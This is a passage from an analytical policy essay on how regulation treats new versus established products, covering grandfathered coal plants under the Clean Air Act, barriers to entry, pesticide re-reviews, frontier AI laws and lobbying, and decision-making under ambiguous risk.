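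Meanwhile, much of the pressure in Congress has been to ease the review of new chemicals. A Senate committee argued in March 2026 that the process was "both uncertain and costly" and discouraged innovation (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*). According to *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, the Senate's draft bill would leave the rules for evaluating existing chemicals largely alone, whereas a House draft would revise them too. Environmental groups think the EPA already approves new chemicals too easily, and in August two of them sued over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors. With the midterm elections approaching, Congress put off the amendments and extended the EPA's power to collect fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). If Congress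 passes something like the Senate's draft, safer substitutes may reach the market sooner, but the EPA will find it no easier to remove the chemicals they are meant to replace.

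## What exempting old power plants did to pollution

Coal-fired power plants are a better test of an exemption's effects than industrial chemicals are, because old and new plants sell the same product, the rules clearly depended on when construction began, and US government data on individual boilers go back to 1985.

### The rules of 1970 and 1977

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to a national limit on sulphur dioxide from new power plants. A large coal boiler built after 1971 could release at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, roughly the heat from burning 40 kilograms of coal. An owner could meet the limit by buying low-sulphur coal.

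Congress made the rules much stricter in 1977. New plants had to go through New Source Review, a permit process that took an average of 16 months for new coal boilers between 2002 and 2014. They also had to remove up to 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their coal, so low-sulphur coal was no longer enough. In practice they needed a scrubber, which takes the gas out of the smoke. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather’s boiler*, cite government estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Economists often call all of these 1977 requirements New Source Review.

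Boilers were exempt from the 1977 requirements if construction had started before mid-September 1978, and those from before 1971 were also exempt from the earlier limit. According to Potts in *Trading Grandfathered Air*, no federal rule covered most of the oldest plants' emissions. States regulated these plants, but usually less strictly than the federal government regulated new ones.

Congress expected the exemption to cover fewer plants over time as old ones closed, since people then thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But over 40 per cent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

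### Why an owner keeps the old plant

An example with invented numbers shows why an owner might keep an old plant. Suppose the old plant produces electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour and a new one would produce it at $28, including construction costs, so the owner replaces the old plant. Now suppose a law requires pollution controls on new plants only. If the controls raise the new plant's cost to $33 per megawatt-hour, the owner keeps the old one.

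| Option | Cost per megawatt-hour | Units of pollution per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Old plant | $30 | 20 |
| New plant without controls | $28 | 10 |
| New plant with controls | $33 | 2 |

The strict rule therefore leads to 20 units of pollution, whereas a rule that required no controls would have led to 10. Once the old plant's costs pass $33, the owner builds the new plant with controls, and the strict rule leads to 2 units instead of 10.

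How much damage the rule does depends on how slowly the old plant wears out. If the plant's costs rise by 50 cents a year, the owner replaces it after six years. By then the strict rule has caused 60 extra units of pollution for each megawatt-hour of yearly output. After that, the rule reduces pollution by 8 units a year, so offsetting the extra pollution takes another seven and a half years. If the old plant's costs rise by only 10 cents a year, the owner replaces it after 30 years, and offsetting the extra pollution takes a further 37.

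The example also assumes that a new plant always replaces an old one. When demand for electricity is growing, companies build some new plants in addition to the old ones, and the strict rule cuts the pollution from each of those by 8 units. Each old plant that the rule keeps open adds 10 units. So even if owners keep old plants open, as critics of the exemption say, the strict rule reduces total pollution when companies build more than 1.25 additional plants for each old plant kept open.

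### How long the exempt boilers ran

Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler*, tested whether owners kept exempt boilers for longer. The 2022 draft used records on 1,238 coal boilers at 429 power plants from 1985 to 2017, including 542 boilers that retired in that period. The researchers compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, adjusting for differences such as size, age, location and fuel prices. To separate the effect of the exemption from that of other sulphur rules, they reconstructed decades of state regulations from old legal codes and asked some power plants when construction had started.

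In the published version of the study, the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, which implies a fall from about 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. At those rates, 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after twenty years, compared with 44 if they had faced the same rules as new ones. The exemption also added about 1,150 hours, or 48 full days, to a boiler's yearly operation. The extra sulphur dioxide did up to an estimated $2.5 billion of damage a year.

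These results depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the draft's raw data, exempt boilers ran less than regulated ones and were more likely to have retired, presumably because they were older and smaller. The effect of the exemption is hard to separate from the effect of age, because almost every exempt boiler is older than almost every regulated one. Bialek and colleagues argued that any remaining error probably makes the exemption look less important than it was, because newer boilers are more efficient and so should survive longer. They also found that the exemption had less effect where state sulphur rules were strict or where the local air failed federal standards. This is what one would expect if the exemption was the cause, because old plants in those places had less of an advantage over new ones.

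The estimate of the damage is much less certain than the estimate of the effect on retirement. The draft put the damage at up to $65 billion a year, 26 times the published figure, even though its estimated effects on retirement and operating hours were smaller.

### Repairs that could end the exemption

Congress put one limit on the exemption. An old plant lost it if the owner made a major modification that increased emissions, but routine maintenance was allowed. Owners and the EPA have argued ever since about which projects count as routine maintenance.

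Duke Energy, a large power company, tested this limit. By the late 1980s, some of its exempt plants were in such bad condition that they were often or always out of service. Duke would normally have scrapped them, but between 1988 and 2000 it instead replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit (not adjusted for decades of inflation). The dispute reached the Supreme Court, as Rabinowitsh recounts in *Bringing New Source Review Back*. In 2007 the Court held that the EPA could consider a plant's yearly emissions, not only its hourly emissions. This matters because a repaired plant may pollute no more per hour than before but run for many more hours.

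Such a limit can also lead owners to avoid useful improvements. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) describes Detroit Edison's plan to fit two turbines with better blades, which would have saved fuel. In 2000, an EPA official decided that this would be a major modification. To avoid installing new controls, the company agreed not to run the plant harder than it had before the work.

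Bushnell and Wolfram wanted to know whether such cases were common. The government had barely enforced the limit on modifications until the late 1990s. In November 1999, it sued seven power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back as far as 20 years, and asked for penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. Owners of plants without scrubbers now risked having to buy them. Owners of plants that already had scrubbers had much less to lose, so the economists used those plants for comparison.

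They found some evidence that the plants at risk had cut investment more than the others, but no clear effect on operating costs or fuel efficiency. A later version of the paper, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found no clear effect on emissions either. The power industry had called New Source Review the greatest barrier to efficiency at existing plants. If that had been true, the fuel data should probably have shown some sign of it, although the effects of neglected investment may take longer to appear than the few years the study covered.

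These findings do not contradict those of Bialek-Gregory and colleagues, who tested whether having the exemption kept plants open. Bushnell and Wolfram mostly tested whether owners who feared losing the exemption looked after their plants differently. Bushnell and Wolfram's results on plant retirements were mixed. Old plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to retire than old plants elsewhere, the opposite of what the replacement example predicts. But they were much less likely to retire if the surrounding areas were strict too, possibly because their owners had no lightly regulated county nearby in which to build a replacement.

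The government has repeatedly tried to let owners do more work on old plants. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, examined the changes the Bush administration began making in 2002. They accepted the administration's claim that looser rules would encourage some useful modernisation, but argued that the looser rules would also discourage modernisation that would otherwise happen. In the replacement example, an owner who is free to refurbish the $30 plant has even less reason to build the $33 one.

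The same dispute continued on 28 July 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld a change made during President Trump's first term to the rules for deciding which modifications trigger a new review (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*). Industry had long complained that the old rules made upgrades too expensive, while environmental groups called the change a loophole for large polluters (Guillén 2026, *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*). Both could be right, since an upgrade can reduce a plant's pollution per megawatt-hour and also keep it open for another decade.

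### Whether total pollution rose

The evidence that exempt plants stayed open longer doesn't establish that strict rules for new plants made the air dirtier. Heutel (2010) examined this question directly in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, using data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, including boilers that burned oil and gas. In 1985, 87 per cent of the boilers were exempt from the federal standards for new plants.

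Heutel built a model in which the owner of each boiler decides every year whether to scrap it, whether to replace it with a coal boiler or another kind, whether to add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal, and how hard to run it. An owner who scraps an exempt boiler loses the exemption. Heutel fitted the model to what owners had actually done, then simulated what they would have done under different rules.

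In one simulation he loosened the standards for new plants in 1985. Owners built more new boilers, as critics of the strict standards would expect, but total emissions rose. Stricter standards reduced investment in new boilers without increasing emissions. This happened because standards for new plants affect which fuel owners choose as well as whether they build. Loose standards made coal more attractive, so many of the additional boilers burned coal, while strict standards favoured oil and gas, which were cleaner.

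The replacement example changes if the owner can also build a gas plant that costs $29.50 per megawatt-hour and emits almost no sulphur dioxide. With no controls required, the owner still builds the $28 coal plant and emits 10 units. Strict controls raise the coal plant's cost to $33, so the owner replaces the old plant with the gas plant, which immediately cuts emissions to almost nothing. Whether strict controls backfire depends on whether a cleaner alternative costs less than keeping the old plant.

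Heutel also simulated ending the exemption in 1985, so that old boilers faced the same standards as new ones. In the simulation, emissions in 1995 were 60 per cent lower. The exemption therefore did a great deal of harm, even though he estimated that the strict standards for new plants did not increase pollution.

Heutel and Bialek-Gregory and colleagues seem to disagree largely because they compare different things. The $2.5 billion of damage is the difference between the actual rules and rules equally strict for every boiler. It includes the harm from exempt boilers being dirtier for each hour they ran, which would have occurred even if they had all closed on time. Heutel's result that emissions did not rise comes from changing only the standards for new plants and leaving the exemption in place. Both studies agree that old plants should have faced stricter rules. Critics such as Peter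 Huber usually want laxer rules for new plants, which the evidence would support only if such rules would have cleaned the air, and Heutel found the opposite.

The studies also differ in more technical ways. Heutel studied the 1970 standards over ten years that ended just as a new federal sulphur programme began, while Bialek-Gregory and colleagues studied the 1977 rules over a longer, later period. The 2022 draft covered only coal boilers and assumed that coal plants would produce the same total amount of electricity with or without the exemption, so it could not account for a switch from coal to gas. Heutel's conclusion comes from a simulation, and he warned that his model did not allow strict rules to speed up the invention of better controls.

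Earlier research gives him some support. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found in 1993 that the gap between the rules for old and new plants had made power companies' equipment older but had not significantly increased emissions. But the economist Howard Gruenspecht found in 1982 that stricter limits on new cars increased pollution in the short run, because people kept driving their old cars for longer. The difference may be because power companies could switch to gas, while car buyers had no similar option.

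Old power plants still faced some regulation. Under the 1970 Act, states had to bring areas with dirty air up to national standards. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses data on almost every fossil-fuel plant in the country to compare plants in counties that failed the standards with plants in counties that met them. In the counties that failed, plants that had opened before 1963 produced much less electricity after the Act, and newer plants largely made up the difference. This worked against the exemption by moving production away from the plants it protected.

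### The case for exempting old plants

Hsu (2006), a law professor who criticised the exemption, summarised the original arguments for it. One was that pollution controls are much cheaper to build into a new plant than to add to an old one. Another was that owners had relied on the existing rules when they built their plants, and that changing the rules afterwards would discourage investment.

The cost of adding controls to old plants is a weaker argument for exempting them than it looks. Suppose that controls would cost $8 per megawatt-hour at the old plant in the example and $5 at the new one, and that they remove 80 per cent of the pollution from either. The old plant emits twice as much, so its controls would remove 16 units at 50 cents each, while the new plant's would remove 8 units at about 63 cents each. The owner would not even spend the $8, because the old plant would cost $38 with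 controls and a new plant would cost only $33. Ending the exemption would therefore cost $3 per megawatt-hour and remove 18 units, or about 17 cents a unit. Real plants vary a lot, however, and spending millions on a boiler that will close in two years would be wasteful.

The argument about reliance is stronger for owners who built their plants before 1963. Clay and colleagues found that the 1970 Act did little damage to the output of plants that had opened between 1963 and 1971. Congress had passed a first, much weaker Clean Air Act in 1963, and power companies seem to have taken it as a warning. They built taller chimneys and designed some plants so that they could add controls later. Owners who were already preparing for stricter rules can hardly say the rules surprised them.

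Richard Revesz, who worked on the 2025 boiler study and has long criticised the exemption, told a meeting that exempting existing plants is a way to win their owners' support, or at least to "blunt the opposition" (reported in Harvey, 2016). Grist's *moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* adds that legislators can protect their constituents by putting most of the burden on factories not yet built. If Congress would have passed no law without the exemption, the proper comparison is with no law, and the exemption may have been justified.

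Revesz and Jack Lienke nevertheless call the exemption the "tragic flaw" of the Clean Air Act in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review). The law professor Oren disputes their history in *Struggling for Context* (2016), arguing that Congress never meant to exempt old plants. By his account, states were supposed to clean up areas with unhealthy air within three years, and a plant that could not do its part would have to close. Congress added national standards for new plants mainly to stop companies from moving to places with cleaner air and easier rules, a reason that did not apply to existing plants.

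Oren also doubts that Congress could have known in 1970 how much harm the old plants would do far downwind. This is a fair defence of the people who wrote the law, but a weaker one of the law. The state plans focused on air quality near the plants, and some states and federal agencies wanted to let plants rely on tall chimneys, which spread the smoke more widely without reducing it. By 1977 Congress could see that progress was slow, but it still exempted existing plants from the new requirements.

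### When an exemption should end

These arguments all support some help for existing plants, but none supports a permanent exemption. Nash and Revesz conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and cannot be justified as fair. The argument about reliance applies only for as long as the owner expected the plant to last. Someone who built a plant in 1968, expecting it to last 30 years, had received everything he had counted on by 1998. If he then rebuilt the boiler, he was making a new investment, and he knew the rules for new plants.

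A fixed end date would also limit the extra pollution. In the example where the old plant's costs rise by 10 cents a year, the exemption keeps a plant that emits 20 units a year running for 30 years in place of one that emits 2, adding 540 units of pollution. An exemption that expired after ten years would add only 180, because the owner would then replace the plant. An owner who knew the date in advance would have less reason to spend money keeping the old plant running.

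Local governments already do something similar with land. A town that bans billboards may give the owners of existing ones several years to take them down. *Billboards and Big Utilities*, a note in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes two Senate bills from 1998 that would have made exempt power plants meet the standards of New Source Review, one of the bills within ten years. Congress passed neither. This suggests a practical weakness of end dates, since owners powerful enough to get an exemption may be powerful enough to have it extended.

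Congress took a different approach to existing owners in 1990, when it created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Both old and new plants needed a permit for every ton. Existing owners received many of their permits free, based on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. They kept receiving them even if they closed the plant, so the free permits compensated them without giving them a reason to keep an old boiler running.

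In the replacement example, a permit price of $1 per unit would raise the cost of the old plant to $50, the new plant without controls to $38 and the new plant with controls to $35, making the cleanest plant the cheapest. Real permit prices ranged from one cent to $860 a ton and were not reliably high enough to have this effect. New plants also still had to install scrubbers, so the old ones kept part of their advantage. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues found that the exemption still had strong effects long after the market began.

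More recently the EPA has been removing limits from old and new plants alike. Unlike the sulphur rules of the 1970s, its 2024 carbon dioxide standards covered existing coal plants as well as new gas plants. The agency repealed most of these standards on 14 September 2026, partly because, it said, they would have forced many power plants to retire early (EPA, 2026). Experts quoted in *Trump’s ‘largest deregulatory action ever’ in the power sector* (Blum, 2026) said the main immediate effect would be to keep old coal and gas plants running for longer, partly to supply AI data centres.

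The repeal is a reason not to assume that looser rules for new plants would get rid of old ones, because companies may want to run both when demand for electricity is rising quickly. The EPA has also proposed a narrower change that would help new plants without allowing them to pollute more. *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) would let a company start building the parts of a plant that emit nothing while it waits for its permit.

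## Who gains when newcomers face stricter rules

Huber argued that regulators treat new products harshly because nobody complains when a product never reaches the market. But some established companies may want strict entry rules, because keeping newcomers out can raise their profits.

### How a strict rule can raise profits

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this argument about pollution in 1975. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten factories each make 100 units at a cost of $10 a unit, which includes an ordinary return for the owners. Competition keeps the price at $10. The government then cuts pollution by limiting each factory to 80 units and barring new factories. With only 800 units on sale, the price rises to $12, and each factory makes an extra profit of $160, or $1,600 in total. The government could have achieved the same cut with a tax of $2 a unit. Customers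 would still have paid $12, but the government would have collected the $1,600 instead of the factories.

The extra profit lasts only while newcomers stay out. Oates and Portney (2001), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy*, point out that a stricter standard for new plants than for existing ones is also a barrier to entry, so polluters may welcome it. In the earlier power plant example, the price could rise to $33 per megawatt-hour before it paid anyone to build a new plant with controls, so the owner of the exempt $30 plant could earn up to $3 on each megawatt-hour. (State commissions set most American electricity prices in the 1970s, so manufacturers were better placed than power companies to profit in this way.)

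Buchanan and Tullock thought polluters' preference for limits over taxes explained why governments so often limit pollution directly, even though most economists would tax it. In a comment on their article, the economist Gary Yohe argued that the usual preference for taxes was not entirely well-founded because it ignored uncertainty. A government may therefore have a good reason to choose a limit that polluters also like.

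Companies can gain from a rule that raises their own costs if it raises their rivals' costs by more. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, called this "raising rivals' costs". For example, a $20 million safety test adds $2 to the cost of each unit for a company that sells 10 million units, but $40 for one that sells 500,000.

The growth of American environmental law in the 1970s seems to have favoured large plants. Pashigian, in *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, studied the 20 manufacturing industries with the highest pollution control costs relative to output. Between 1972 and 1977 the number of plants in these industries fell by about 6 per cent, although the value of their output grew faster than average. Small plants had been gaining market share until 1972, but by 1977 their share had dropped from 30 to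 25 per cent. Pashigian estimated that it would have been about 32 per cent without the regulation. He could not tell whether the surviving plants earned higher returns, so his study supports the claim about testing and compliance costs better than the claim about extra profits.

### Regional interests in the clean air rules

Regions can also use entry rules against one another. In the 1970s, industry was moving from the Northeast and Midwest to the South and West, where land was cheaper and the air was often cleaner. Strict standards for new factories therefore burdened the South and West more.

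The economist Robert Crandall, whose account of this rivalry Huber took fairly seriously, found that congressional votes for strict controls came mainly from richer states with slow growth. He described the coalition behind the clean air laws as defenders of declining industries, producers of high-sulphur coal, and environmentalists. The coal producers clearly stood to gain from the 1977 rules, because a power company that had to fit a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for low-sulphur coal from elsewhere. Oates and Portney report that Pashigian's *Environmental Regulation* (1985) found a similar regional pattern in support for limits on added pollution in places with clean air.

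Votes that match a region's interests do not prove that those interests decided the outcome. *Regional Conflict and the Clean Air Act* modelled the Senate vote on the 1977 amendment and emphasised party loyalty and ideas of fairness in explaining the votes of senators from states without coal. Oates and Portney also doubt that polluters were the main force behind environmental law, since it cost many of them a great deal. They think it more likely that several groups fought over the rules and that the harm from pollution also mattered. This account seems better because it explains both why Congress regulated power plants at all and why it was easier on the old ones.

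### Companies that wanted their own products banned

Established companies can also use regulation against old products, as happened under American pesticide rules. The chemical company Syngenta and its predecessors had sold the weedkiller metolachlor since 1976. In 1996 Syngenta applied to sell a newer version that worked at about 62.5 per cent of the old dose. The EPA approved it in March 1997, and in April the company asked the agency to cancel its own registrations for the old version, which had recently been the second most widely used weedkiller in the country.

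Generic manufacturers then applied to sell the old version. *Syngenta Crop v. US Enviro. Protect., et al* (2011), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, describes how Syngenta petitioned the EPA to refuse the applications and sued when the agency approved them in 2002. The court ruled for the EPA. The agency had concluded in 1995 that most uses of the old version posed no unreasonable risk, but had also classed the new version as reduced-risk because farmers would use less of it. Syngenta therefore had both a commercial motive and a reasonable environmental argument.

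In *For Safety or Profit?*, Perlman (2019) argues that such behaviour is routine. When a patent runs out, generic competitors push down the price. The company that invented the product would rather sell a patented replacement, and a ban on the old product removes the cheap alternative.

Perlman tracked changes between 1996 and 2015 in the legal limit on each pesticide's residue in food. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), she found that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of these changes, even after she controlled for the pesticides' main safety characteristics. The limits had become stricter on older, less profitable products. She also found that, in petitions to the EPA, companies asked for stricter limits on their own less profitable pesticides, while farm groups showed no such pattern.

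The rules for re-reviewing old pesticides came from a campaign for more caution. In *How Precaution Begets Bias*, Perlman (2023) found from the history of the pesticide laws that innovative companies had pushed for the re-review, while generic manufacturers opposed it. Missing evidence counts against a product under such a review, so the company that knows most about an old pesticide can get it restricted by declining to supply studies in its favour. This doesn't always work. In the 1990s the makers of metolachlor, including Syngenta, failed to submit data that the EPA had demanded, and the agency left the product on the market anyway.

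The tactic is also less common with medicines. Winslett (2024), in *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk*, reports that Perlman looked at about 200 cases since 2000 in which someone asked the FDA to decide whether a discontinued drug had left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective. Drug companies behaved as her theory predicts in only nine, and got the decision they wanted in three. Winslett mainly criticizes her for not testing rival explanations directly enough. For example, old pesticides might have drawbacks that her safety measures miss. *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, which covers 2,722 uses that the EPA re-reviewed, found that dietary risk influenced the agency's measures to reduce exposure, so both health and profit probably shaped the results.

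Even so, Perlman's evidence limits the claim that regulation favours what is old. The exemption for coal plants protected old equipment, but the re-review of pesticides helped new products replace old ones. Established companies could gain in both cases, because power companies owned the old plants and chemical companies owned the patents on the new pesticides. A new pesticide still needs full approval before anyone can sell it, so pesticide regulation is not simply biased against either new or old products.

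In the pesticide case, the re-review may sometimes have helped safer new products replace dangerous old ones, which also complicates the usual complaint about lost lives. But if the old pesticide was already safe enough, farmers paid more for very little added safety. Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2007 that rich countries' residue limits hurt farmers who could not afford the newer chemicals.

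### Whom the AI laws burden

Unlike the Clean Air Act, existing American laws on frontier AI place most of their duties on the largest incumbents rather than on new companies with little revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that the laws in California and New York apply mainly to developers that train very large models and earn at least $500 million a year. Using estimates made in May 2026, CSIS calculated that these thresholds would cover only three models, from OpenAI and xAI. The true number is probably higher, because companies rarely publish how much computing they use.

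The revenue test makes a big difference to competition. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1 per cent of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue, but half from a start-up with $10 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a threshold based on computing alone would cover more and more developers as computing became cheaper. A rule aimed at a few very large companies could then become a barrier to their smaller competitors. They suggest regulating companies based on a measure such as their total annual spending on AI research instead.

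Exempting small companies can leave dangerous models unregulated. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. When a newcomer's model is as dangerous as an established company's, a law cannot both exempt the newcomer and treat the two models alike.

A strict limit on AI risk could have different effects from these laws. If every developer had to prove that its model carried almost no chance of catastrophe, the tests might be too expensive for all but the largest companies. And if the requirement applied only to new models, the owners of existing ones would gain in the same way as the owners of exempt power plants. They would lose that advantage if existing models also had to meet the limit. If nobody could meet it, no company would profit from a protected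 market.

### What AI companies lobbied for

Large developers' lobbying only partly supports the idea that they want strict rules to keep others out. In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models, an obvious barrier to entry. A year later it opposed SB 1047, as did Google and Meta. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and to be able to shut their models down. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

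Smaller firms did not welcome SB 1047, although it exempted them by applying mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill. Many start-ups build their products on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so they could lose from a rule that discouraged the release of such models even if it did not apply to them directly. Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models, warned that the bill would have this effect.

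Large developers were more willing to accept the lighter laws that followed. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, while OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. In New York, however, the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development and includes Meta and IBM, campaigned against the RAISE Act. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". When the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, ran for Congress, he became the first target of a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Illinois kept mandatory outside audits in its law.

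At the federal level, Anthropic has lobbied for its own bill and published a model framework for legislators in 2025. The framework applied only to the largest developers, so it would not have burdened start-ups. But CSIS compared nine frameworks and rated Anthropic's one of the two lightest, and the only one of the nine without security measures such as protecting a model from theft.

In Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*, the economist Raghuram Rajan argues that when a government regulates a new industry early, the older businesses threatened by that industry dominate the debate and push for heavy rules. When a government waits, the new industry grows rich enough to weaken the rules. Rajan thinks Europe tends to make the first mistake and the United States the second. American AI laws partly support his theory, since the strictest proposals failed and those close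 to companies' existing practice passed. So far, the influence of large developers seems to have made American AI law too weak more often than too strict.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Companies could also restrict competition by agreeing among themselves, without any law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

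The economic argument resembles Buchanan and Tullock's. The ten factories could have raised the price to $12 by secretly agreeing to make less. Similarly, AI companies that agreed to slow down could save billions on new models while charging subscribers the same. Such an agreement would be a risky way to make money, though, because Meta and the Chinese developers are not among the defendants and could win over dissatisfied customers.

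The companies' public support for a slowdown is also weak evidence that they agreed to one. Since 1961 the US Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. The subscribers would probably need to show that the companies had promised one another to slow down, not just that they had asked the government to make everyone do so.

### A profitable rule can address a real danger

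Economists call a coalition like the one behind the pesticide re-review "Baptists and bootleggers". Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983 to describe support for bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists backed on moral grounds and bootleggers backed because they sold more when the shops were shut. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm later fought SB 1047, applied it to AI in a 2023 essay. He accused some people who warned about AI of hoping to profit from regulation, but he accepted that their arguments deserved an answer regardless of their motives.

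A rule can enrich a company whether or not the danger is real. US clean air laws helped declining regions and producers of high-sulphur coal, but coal smoke was also killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Dismissing that danger because of who gained from the rules would have been a serious mistake.

A financial motive makes a company's own testimony less reliable. Syngenta's warnings about metolachlor deserved suspicion because it had a replacement to sell. The closest parallel in AI would be a company that keeps its own models private and warns about its competitors' open-weight models. But AI companies also warn about the models they are building. Those warnings are harder to explain as attacks on rivals, although they may advertise how powerful the models are. The companies' word also isn't the only evidence of danger. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so he could speak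 freely about the risks.

The profits still matter when a government weighs a rule, since they come from customers who face higher prices and fewer choices. Governments can reduce this harm to customers without tolerating more risk. American pesticide law, for example, lets generic manufacturers rely on the original company's safety studies after a period of exclusive use, often in return for payment. An AI regulator could similarly pay for shared safety tests, so that small developers would not have to invent and fund their own.

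## Unknown probabilities, irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Regulators often don't know how dangerous a new product is. Peter Huber thought this was no reason to treat new hazards differently, because people are ignorant about old ones too. Economists and decision theorists, who have studied the problem more formally, disagree about whether an unknown probability is a reason for caution, but they have worked out fairly exactly when trying something new is better than waiting.

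### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it is the colour he bet on.

Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix. If a player prefers the known urn for a bet on red, he seems to think that fewer than half the balls in the other urn are red. That would mean more than half are black, so he should prefer the other urn for a bet on black. But he prefers the known urn for that bet too, and no estimate of the secret mix can explain both choices.

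Ellsberg concluded that people care about both the probability of an outcome and ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probability itself. Ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if the experts contradict one another. Ellsberg ran no formal experiment and relied on the answers of people he asked, but many of them knew the theory they were violating. Leonard Savage, who wrote the standard axioms of rational choice, was among those who violated them and, on reflection, wanted to keep their choices.

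Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning | Worst plausible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". This violates Savage's axioms, because adding yellow to both bets should not change which one is better.

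The last column of the table suggests a rule that would produce these choices. The player works out each bet's average result under every plausible probability, then picks the bet whose worst average is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a mathematical foundation in 1989. It is less pessimistic than choosing by the worst possible outcome, which could not rank these bets because the player could win nothing on any of them.

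A regulator who followed the rule would apply a novelty premium without considering a product's age. Suppose a familiar product kills 10 people per million users each year, while a new one kills either 2 or 18, with equal odds. Both kill 10 on average, but the worst plausible figure for the new one is 18, so the regulator keeps it off the market. He would do the same if he thought 2 much more likely than 18, because under the rule the likelihood of the bad case doesn't matter once it counts as plausible.

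### How people treat unknown risks

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, describe a survey that asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company and choose which of two drugs to sell. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but some scientists thought it was harmless and others thought it might kill one in 50,000. Fifty-seven per cent of the judges chose the old drug, although it would be expected to kill about 33 more people for every 10 million patients.

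The judges' main reason was that the uncertain drug could expose the company to more liability. The survey is therefore better evidence of how they expected courts to behave than of their own attitude to ambiguity. But if they were right about the courts, the law gives companies a reason to keep selling the more dangerous drug.

Ordinary people also seem willing to pay a lot to remove poorly understood risks. For *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (2019), Viscusi, Joel Huber and Bell told Americans that tests had found traces of prescription drugs in tap water and that scientists did not know whether they were harmful. On average, respondents would pay $157 a year to remove the traces. At the usual American value of about $10 million per life saved, that amount makes sense only if the drugs kill about 5,000 people a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work.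 The World Health Organization had found no good case for extra water treatment, because the doses were typically less than a thousandth of what a patient would take.

The 5,000 figure is probably too high, because it treats a household's payment as if it protected only one person. Dividing the payment among the members of an average household would lower the implied toll to about 2,000. Some respondents may have been paying to avoid illness as well as death. Even so, the sums look excessive for a risk that may be close to zero.

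Viscusi and colleagues also found that people would pay less after the story had been in the news longer, and suggested that familiarity had calmed them. If so, this would be direct evidence of a novelty premium. But the earlier surveys ran in May and August 2008 and the later ones between December 2008 and October 2009, so the financial crisis may have made people less willing to pay for anything.

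### Whether avoiding ambiguity is a mistake

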